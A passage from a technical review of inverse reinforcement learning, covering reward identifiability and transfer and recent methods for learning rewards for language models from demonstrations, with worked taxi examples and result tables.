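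The general theorem requires "decomposable" dynamics. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and the dynamics are decomposable if a chain of links connects every pair of states. Under such dynamics, a learned state-only reward that reproduces the expert's soft-optimal policy equals the true reward up to a constant, so it gives the right policy under any transition probabilities.

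Cao and colleagues point out that this condition is not always enough. If there is only one action, random transitions may link all the states, but the expert makes no choices to learn from. Having more actions does not necessarily help. Suppose a driver can take short or long fares. From any district, a short fare has a 50% chance of ending in the centre, 30% in the north and 20% in the south. For a long fare, the chances are 20%, 30% and 50%. All three districts are linked, but both kinds of fare are equally likely to end in the north, so the driver's choices reveal nothing about the reward there.

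Decomposability is necessary and sufficient if transitions are deterministic, or if every state has at least as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes decomposable environments where AIRL cannot recover the reward, and proposes a condition on the rank of the transition matrix instead.

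The data can contradict the state-only assumption. Any state-only reward produces the same odds of turning left at the harbour taxi rank as at the station rank. If a driver turned left 71% of the time at the harbour and 50% at the station, the reward would also have to depend on the turn. Many driving preferences, such as a dislike of hard left turns, are naturally about actions.

### The same preferences in a second setting

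A second expert can remove the ambiguity without restricting the reward. Cao and colleagues consider two experts with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Each expert's policy gives an expression for r that involves that expert's unknown value function, and equating the two expressions gives linear equations in the two value functions. Now consider the same equations with the two policies set equal, so that the policy terms cancel. If every solution has a constant value function for at least one expert, the reward is determined up to a constant. The theorem assumes the analyst knows both policies, both discount factors, all the transition probabilities and the entropy weight.

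For example, suppose a second driver at the ranks ignores the future (γ = 0) and turns left half the time. Left and right turns must then have the same immediate reward. The first driver's preference for left turns must come from where they lead, which makes the harbour worth 1 more than the station.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano et al., 2022) turns this into a condition that a computer can check. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the matrix formed by placing the two environments' shaping terms side by side has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. On a 100-cell grid, two levels of randomness in the moves were enough to determine the reward up to a constant, as were two discount factors.

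A deadline can make a second expert unnecessary. On the last step of a shift, the driver has no future to consider, so the driver's choice reflects only the immediate reward and any known payment at the end. Cao and colleagues prove that one expert's changing behaviour before a deadline can determine a reward that doesn't change over time, up to a constant. The result requires that the expert can reach every state in the same number of steps, and that different sequences of actions lead to sufficiently different patterns of visits.

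Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to recover the reward if part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions. For example, a driver may enjoy rainy days but cannot make it rain, so their driving does not reveal how much they like rainy days.

### Transfer with limited data

For rewards that explain behaviour exactly, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward gives the right policy after every small change in the transition probabilities and for every limit on unsafe behaviour only if it is determined up to a constant. The theorem covers entropy and other strictly convex penalties that keep every action's probability positive. With an unrestricted reward and only one environment, this condition is never met.

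Safety limits can also hide how strongly an expert prefers an action. If the expert would take an action 88% of the time but a rule caps it at 75%, the expert takes it 75% of the time, and would do the same if the preference were stronger.

Even a successful rank test can be misleading when data are finite. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show this with a two-state example in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In a taxi version of the example, the dispatcher in the first environment ignores the driver's choice, so the driver makes each choice equally often, whichever taxi rank is better. In the second environment, one choice at the station raises the chance of staying there by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any positive β, but at β = 0.01, a driver who prefers the harbour makes that choice 49.8% of the time,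 and one who prefers the station makes it 50.2% of the time. Separating these rates by two standard errors takes about 50,000 recorded choices. An analyst who gets the preference backwards will predict 29% left turns in the original town instead of 71%.

The 2024 paper therefore measures how different the two environments are. The shaping terms of each environment form a subspace, and both subspaces contain the constants. The second principal angle, θ₂, measures the angle between them apart from that shared direction. If both experts are within ε of optimal for the learned reward, its policy loses at most

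ε / (c sin²(θ₂/2))

in any new environment, where c depends on the size of the problem, the rewards and the entropy weight. The proof requires every policy to visit every state. At small angles, halving θ₂ makes the bound four times as large. The constant can make the bound useless in practice. For rewards up to 1, γ = 0.9 and an entropy weight of 1, the bound contains a factor of exp(20), or about 485 million.

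A reward learned from one environment can't transfer exactly to all nearby environments, but a companion theorem shows that the loss is small if the reward fits well and the largest angle between the old and new shaping subspaces is small. In a grid test with two experts facing winds from different directions, stronger winds increased θ₂ and improved transfer.

An analyst who can choose the environments may need fewer demonstrations. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that if the analyst can choose any environment, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose from a fixed list instead. Their method first tries each environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one that would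 add most to what the earlier demonstrations revealed. With linear rewards and a known noise level, the loss across the list falls roughly as 1/n for n demonstrations. In environments outside the list, there may be a further loss that more demonstrations can't remove, because it depends on parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on simulated problems with 20 states and five actions, giving each method 100 demonstrations. The table shows the largest loss across 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100, for two kinds of training list. In the first, all ten environments differ from one another to a similar degree, and in the second, some pairs are much more alike than others.

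| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen environments, no first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Chosen environments, with first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

A reward learned in one environment transferred worse than a copied policy, so learning a reward does not guarantee better transfer. The version without the first phase did best, although the proof requires that phase. In a separate maze test, the method often chose mazes with no reachable goal. If an expert wanders evenly in such a maze, this shows that all the reachable squares are equally good.

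### When the expert does not fit the model

These results all assume that the expert takes each action with probability exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ), with the same noise level λ in every state. Gleave and Toyer note that the entropy bonus lets the model represent suboptimal actions as random mistakes. People also make systematic mistakes, which the model can only represent as preferences.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which errors in the assumed model of the demonstrator are harmless. They call a model robust to an error if the inferred reward is still equivalent to the true one, meaning that both rank all policies in the same order. They prove that two rewards are equivalent exactly when they differ by some combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between possible next states without changing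 its expected value.

By a lemma in the same paper, a model is robust only to behaviour that it would predict for an equivalent reward. Shaping and moving reward between next states do not change the policy that the causal-entropy model predicts, so the only equivalent change that does is multiplying the reward by a positive constant. A wrong noise level is therefore the only harmless error. If λ is really 2 and the analyst assumes 1, the recovered reward is half the true one, which ranks policies in the same order. Any other error that the model can fit gives a non-equivalent reward in at least some cases.

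Differences in noise level between experts can also distort the recovered reward. Suppose a second driver works at the ranks after the one-way system is reversed and has λ = 2, and so turns right 61% of the time instead of 71%. An analyst who assumes λ = 1 for both drivers can fit both policies exactly, but concludes that the harbour is worth only 0.75 more than the station and that a left turn is itself worth 0.225 more than a right turn. The apparent preference for left turns is entirely due to assuming the wrong noise level.

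Assuming the wrong discount factor distorts the recovered balance between present and future rewards. Suppose a driver who waits for a passenger gets a reward of −1 now and a fare worth 2 at the next step. With γ = 0.9, the log-odds of waiting are 0.8, so the driver waits 69% of the time. An analyst who knows the immediate reward but assumes γ = 0.5 infers a fare worth 3.6. If passengers then start paying in advance, the driver waits 73% of the time, but the analyst predicts 93%. Rust's bus-engine estimates showed the same problem with real records.

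There is evidence that people depart from the model. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 work by Orsini and colleagues that found observable differences between human demonstrations and data generated from the standard assumptions. Rolland and colleagues report that economic experiments often reject simple reward functions and find behavioural biases. The slightly better route predictions of the Google Maps hybrid model also suggest that people depart from it. None of this shows how wrong the inferred rewards are, which is much harder to measure because nobody has a person's true reward for comparison.

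### Predicting behaviour without recovering the reward

Predicting behaviour in the original environment does not require identifying the true reward, because every reward in the set predicts the same behaviour there. The log-loss guarantee from 2010 holds for any expert with the given feature expectations, even one that does not follow the model. Skalse and Abate also accept that the true reward is not essential for imitation.

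Rolland and colleagues prove that the learned reward is guaranteed to give the right policy in a new environment if and only if observing an expert there would not narrow the set of possible rewards further. On a windy grid with 400 states, no number of experts could determine the reward, because the wind changes regardless of what the agent does. But experts from four environments with different winds were enough to predict behaviour under any other distribution of wind directions.

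A similar result appeared in a model of a firm's investment decisions, which also has 400 states. Two environments that differed in how much productivity varied at random gave a matrix of rank 552, far below the 799 needed to determine the reward. The learned reward still predicted investment in a third environment with much more variation. Under the assumption that the reward was a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities, the first two environments determined the weights exactly.

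This is a good reason not to insist on recovering the true reward. But prediction in a new environment still depends on the model of the expert. The two taxi drivers with different noise levels satisfy the rank condition, and the analyst's reward fits both exactly. If new roads make both turns lead to the harbour, that reward predicts 56% left turns, but the drivers turn left 50% of the time.

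## 2024 to 2026: learning rewards for language models from demonstrations

After training a large language model on a huge body of text, developers usually fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses. The standard method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is a form of behavioural cloning that raises the probability of the demonstrated responses. Since 2024, several groups have tried to learn a reward from the same demonstrations and use it to train the model further.

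### Tokens and whole responses

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Each action appends its token to the text, so transitions are known and deterministic. Because there is also normally no discounting, the soft Bellman equation is linear in exp V, as in the 2008 backward pass.

The difficulty is the number of states. On a road network, the backward pass saves work because many routes share the same endings. In text, the state includes everything written so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. The states form a tree, and the backward pass has no shared endings to reuse.

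An analyst can also treat the whole response y to a prompt x as a single action. The soft value is then

V(x) = log Σ exp r(x,y),

where the sum runs over all possible responses. This is an explicit formula, like log Z for the loaded die, but nobody can evaluate it. Llama 3, for example, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which gives roughly 5 × 10⁵¹⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. Nearly all of these are gibberish, so plain entropy is also a poor thing to maximise here.

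Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial, therefore use the common alternative, which is to penalise departures from a reference model π_ref, such as the model after SFT. The policy maximises expected reward minus β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from π_ref, and the solution is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

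The soft value becomes β log Z(x). Boularias and colleagues used the same relative-entropy form in 2011, but here the baseline policy is a language model, called the reference model. Z(x) is now an average over the reference model's responses, so sampling can estimate it in principle. But the number of samples needed again grows exponentially with the divergence between the new policy and the reference. A divergence of 20 nats would take about 485 million responses for each prompt.

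### When the partition function cancels

Suppose a customer asks a taxi firm's chatbot about a late taxi, and only three responses are possible: a curt reply, an apology, and an apology with an arrival time. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. Then Z is 2.154, and the new probabilities are about 28%, 38% and 34%.

Rearranging the formula for π gives the reward of any response:

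r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to the prompt, so subtracting the curt reply's reward from the apology's cancels it. This gives the true difference, log(0.379/0.3) − log(0.279/0.6) = 1, without computing Z.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, relies on this cancellation. It trains on pairs of responses in which someone preferred one to the other. In the usual model of such choices, the probability of preferring y to y′ is σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). DPO replaces the two rewards with the log ratios above and fits the policy directly, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

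Fitting the policy directly no longer requires it to have the form π_ref exp(r/β)/Z. The tutorial gives an example with three responses, where the reference model never produces the third and the data contain only a preference for the first over the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when the second response has probability zero, regardless of how the policy divides the remaining probability between the first and the third. A policy of the required form would never produce the third.

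A demonstration has no rival response to subtract. Its log-likelihood is

log π(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z(x),

and Z stays. Raising the reward of the apology makes the apology more likely, but by how much depends on the rewards of all the other responses. The tutorial describes the difference as modelling a preference for one response over all possible responses, rather than over one other. If only two responses exist and the reference model gives them equal probability, the two problems coincide.

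### The tutorial's method

For demonstrations, the tutorial by Zeng and colleagues sets up a contest. The reward maximises, and the policy minimises, the average of

r(x,y) − r(x,y′) + β KL(π‖π_ref),

where y is a demonstrated response and y′ is one that the policy generates. With the best policy for a given reward, this is the negative of the dual objective. Since transitions are deterministic, it also equals β times the log-likelihood plus a constant, even for a small set of demonstrations.

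For a fixed policy, the objective is linear in the reward, so the reward could grow without limit. In practice, Zeng and colleagues train the reward to maximise log σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), as if someone had preferred each demonstration y to the model's own response y′, and then update the policy. In the first round, the reference model generates y′. If the reward can be any function, the best one is then the log ratio of the demonstrators' probability of a response to the reference model's, up to a constant for each prompt. With β = 1, this is also the maximum-entropy reward. But if the policy comes to match the demonstrations, the reward approaches a constant, as in generative adversarial imitation learning.

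The test used Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, after SFT on UltraChat, a collection of machine-generated dialogues that also served as the demonstrations. On MT-Bench, where a language model scores answers to 80 two-part questions on a 10-point scale, the score rose from 5.37 after SFT to 6.33 after one round and 6.60 after two. SPIN, which applies the DPO loss to the same kind of artificial pairs, scored 6.16 after one round but fell to 3.29 after two. These results support using a separate reward model, but they come from one starting model.

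Demonstrations can also supplement real comparisons. A reward model trained on comparisons alone picked the better response in 71.2% of test pairs, averaged over four categories. Training on both comparisons and demonstrations raised this to 72.6%. The gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%.

### Fine-tuning as inverse soft Q-learning

SFT avoids the partition function in a simpler way. A language model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token and divides the exponentiated scores by their sum. The probabilities of all responses therefore add up to one automatically. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, argue that this makes SFT a form of inverse reinforcement learning. They treat the logits as soft Q-values. IQ-Learn's objective, with no discounting and no reward regulariser, is then the average over demonstrations of

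Σₜ [Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(s₀).

V is zero at the end of the response, so regrouping the values gives Σₜ [Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ)], the log-likelihood that SFT maximises.

The equivalence is correct, but it holds because the reward is unrestricted, so searching for the best reward is the same as searching for the best policy. The tutorial presents requiring a policy to be optimal for some reward as an extra constraint that SFT lacks. When the reward is unrestricted, this constraint rules out only policies that produce responses the reference model never would.

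SFT also leaves V undetermined because of potential shaping. Adding 5 to every logit in one state changes no probabilities, but it moves 5 units of implied reward from the previous token to the next. Li and colleagues bound the reward error by the policy error, but their theorem requires a strongly convex reward regulariser. The equivalence with SFT holds only without a regulariser, so the theorem does not cover rewards extracted from SFT.

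The earlier *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) added a regulariser. It used IQ-Learn's loss for recorded data, which is −log π(a|s) plus λ times the square of the implied reward. Setting λ to zero gives SFT. This is a version of the regularised maximum-entropy problem, and it takes less compute because training needs no responses from the model. However, if each prompt has a single demonstration and V can take any value in each state, then for any policy, some V makes every implied reward zero. The penalty can therefore only help through the neural network's sharing of parameters between states.

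Wulfmeier and colleagues tested this on PaLM2 and on T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, using tasks such as summarising news and solving school mathematics problems. They report that it performed as well as or better than SFT, with clear gains in mathematics, and produced more varied responses. This variety is useful if developers later want people to compare several responses to the same prompt. The adversarial method in the comparison had to start from an SFT model and needed extra loss terms to keep it stable.

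### Rewards from log ratios

Li and colleagues extract a reward for each token from two stages of SFT:

r(s,a) = log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_half(a|s),

where π_half is the model halfway through fine-tuning. They subtract the second term because log probabilities are never positive, so log π_SFT alone would favour short responses. In a worked pay calculation, changing the overtime multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2 lowered the reward of the wrong digit while leaving most other rewards about the same.

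They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained them further with this reward on the same prompts. GPT-4o preferred the new responses over those from the SFT model in 55% to 67% of comparisons, depending on the model and the benchmark. Without the halfway model, the range was 40% to 51%. Adding V back into the reward lowered the win rates by about 2 to 9 points, as expected if SFT does not determine V.

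*Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses the pretrained model instead of the halfway model and gives the reward for the whole response at its end. It then applies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy.

If a log ratio is just another description of what SFT learned, it is not obvious why training on it should help. Suppose that the pretrained model apologises to customers 20% of the time and the SFT model 40%. With the pretrained model as reference and β = 1, the best policy for the log-ratio reward is exactly the SFT model, and nothing changes. With the SFT model as reference, the best policy is instead proportional to

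π_SFT × (π_SFT/π_pretrained)^(1/β).

At β = 0.5, one of the penalties that Zhang and colleagues tried, this policy apologises 83% of the time, which is a further shift in the direction that SFT moved the model. If 40% of the demonstrations contained an apology, the policy now imitates them less closely, although customers may prefer it.

The log ratio can also score responses to prompts that have no demonstration. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the Tulu-v2 collection of 326,000 demonstrations, then ran PPO using only the prompts from a second data set.

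| Training of Mistral-7B | Average over four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 21.81 |
| SFT, two passes through the data | 29.96 |
| SFT, extended | 24.22 |
| SPIN | 28.29 |
| Self-Rewarding PPO | 32.43 |

More passes through the same demonstrations would not have produced the gain, because extended SFT did poorly. Part of the gain may be due to response length. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares responses, the win rate rose from 4.6% to 13.2%, but with a correction for length it rose only from 9.0% to 12.5%. LLaMA3-8B's accuracy on graduate-level science questions with written-out reasoning fell from 25.7% to 18.3%, although Zhang and colleagues write that performance improved on all four tasks.

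The two papers report different results from rewarding individual tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that token rewards caused problems with response length. Li and colleagues found that token rewards worked better than a single reward at the end, especially for Mistral-7B, where the single reward did worse than SFT. The different baseline models may explain the conflicting results.

### A reward with eight features

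Restricting the reward is the other way to make it more than a copy of the policy. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) introduces PARED, whose reward depends on only eight features of a response: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a 27-billion-parameter model, the proportions of five topics, and length. A logistic classifier uses these features, their squares and their products to separate demonstrations from the model's responses. The reward is the log of the probability that a response is a demonstration.

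This is adversarial imitation, and Wiliński and colleagues state that they do not estimate a partition function. The method is still closely linked to feature matching, because the classifier can do no better than chance if and only if the averages of all 44 quantities agree. A maximum-entropy reward with 44 weights would match the same averages, but its weights could still be nonzero when the averages matched.

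In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote separate demonstrations for adults and children, and the learner was Qwen2.5-3B. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's, excluding ties. The last column uses different prompts and a different demonstrator. "Direct scores" means training on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, with no learned reward.

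| Training | Qwen, 4,000 demonstrations | Qwen, 500 demonstrations | Gemma, 4,000 demonstrations | Qwen, UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% | 50.1% | 56.1% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% | 51.7% | 71.7% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% | 61.8% | 66.6% |
| SFT, then direct scores | 73.8% | – | 75.9% | – |

PARED after SFT beat SFT alone every time. But the demonstrations may not account for all of the improvement, because the helpfulness and harmlessness scores add a larger model's judgement, which SFT does not have. Comparison with the direct scores separates the two effects, but the results conflict. Learning how to combine the features helped Qwen a lot, while Gemma did better without it. When training started from an SFT model, the features of the model's responses moved further from those of the demonstrations, so closer imitation is unlikely to explain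 the higher win rates.

People can inspect a small reward. When Wiliński and colleagues trained the classifier once and froze it, its weights on length were positive, and the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, compared with 532 in the demonstrations. The win rate was only 58.1%. Retraining the classifier on recent responses kept the average near 648 tokens and gave the 85.8% win rate in the table. A frozen classifier that didn't use length reached 83.7%, so most of the benefit of retraining came from correcting the effect of length.

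### Answers without the reasoning

An explicit reward is more clearly useful when the demonstrations are incomplete. Many models write out their reasoning z before an answer y, but a data set may contain only answers. The likelihood of an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, which is as intractable as the partition function. Training with a reward for the answer avoids this sum, because it only requires sampling reasoning from the model and scoring the answers that result.

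Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, train a judge to distinguish reference answers from generated ones, without showing it any reasoning. The model's only reward is the judge's probability that its answer is a reference answer. This is again adversarial imitation rather than maximum-entropy inference. On three tasks with checkable answers (multiplication, arithmetic puzzles in code, and chemical formulas), the method matched training on actual correctness when the judge was capable enough. In the puzzles, SFT reached about 45%, while after 4,000 steps a model trained with a 32-billion-parameter judge overtook both methods that used a correctness checker. It also trained for longer than they did, so the comparison does not show that the judge is as efficient as a checker.

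### Reconstructing a trained model's reward

Inverse reinforcement learning can also audit a model by inferring what an earlier stage of training rewarded. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to avoid toxic text, using a known classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover this reward from 20,000 pairs of responses. Each pair had one response from the original model and one from the retrained model, which they treated as the preferred response. Their method gives extra weight to "failures", which are pairs that the learned reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

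The loss they call maximum-entropy is −log σ of the difference between the two responses' rewards, divided by a temperature. It compares only two responses, so it needs no partition function. It is still well justified for this task, because the best unrestricted score is the log ratio of the two models' probabilities. If the earlier training reached its optimum, this log ratio equals the training reward divided by β, up to a constant for each prompt. An auditor who can read both models' probabilities could compute the ratio directly. If some pairs are given extra weight, the best score may no longer be this ratio.

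The results below are for Pythia-410M. The middle column shows how well the learned reward separates preferred from rejected responses, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column shows its distance from the true reward after adjusting for scale and shift.

| Method | Separation | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pairwise loss | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failures identified with true labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
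| Failures identified without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels recovers the reward most accurately, but their table shows that it is the least accurate of these three and is best only at separating responses. Auditors would normally not have the true labels. In a retraining test on another model, 6% of responses were toxic with a failure-aware reward, 9% with the standard reward and 4% with the true reward. A reward can therefore be useful for training even if it doesn't reliably describe what the original training rewarded.

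### Gains and costs

SFT processes all tokens of a demonstration in parallel. Most newer methods also have to generate responses token by token, score them and run reinforcement learning.

| Method | Relation to the maximum-entropy problem | Main additions to SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2024 | Solves a regularised version | One extra loss term |
| Zeng and colleagues, 2026 | Starts from it, then trains on artificial pairs | Reward model, generated responses |
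| Li and colleagues | Equates SFT with the unrestricted version, then trains beyond it | Two frozen models, generated responses |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Borrows a log-ratio reward | Two frozen models, a value network, generated responses |
| Wiliński and colleagues | Uses a classifier instead | 27-billion-parameter scorer, generated responses |
| Bou and colleagues | Uses a classifier instead | Judge trained alongside the model, generated responses |

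For a developer who has complete demonstrations, the regularised loss takes the least compute to try. The methods that need more compute make sense mainly when the developer has extra prompts, trustworthy features, or answers without reasoning. The reported gains over SFT are often large enough to matter, but in most of the chat experiments another language model judged the answers. Language models also wrote most of the demonstrations in those experiments, so the results are weak evidence about learning from people, whose behaviour is less consistent.
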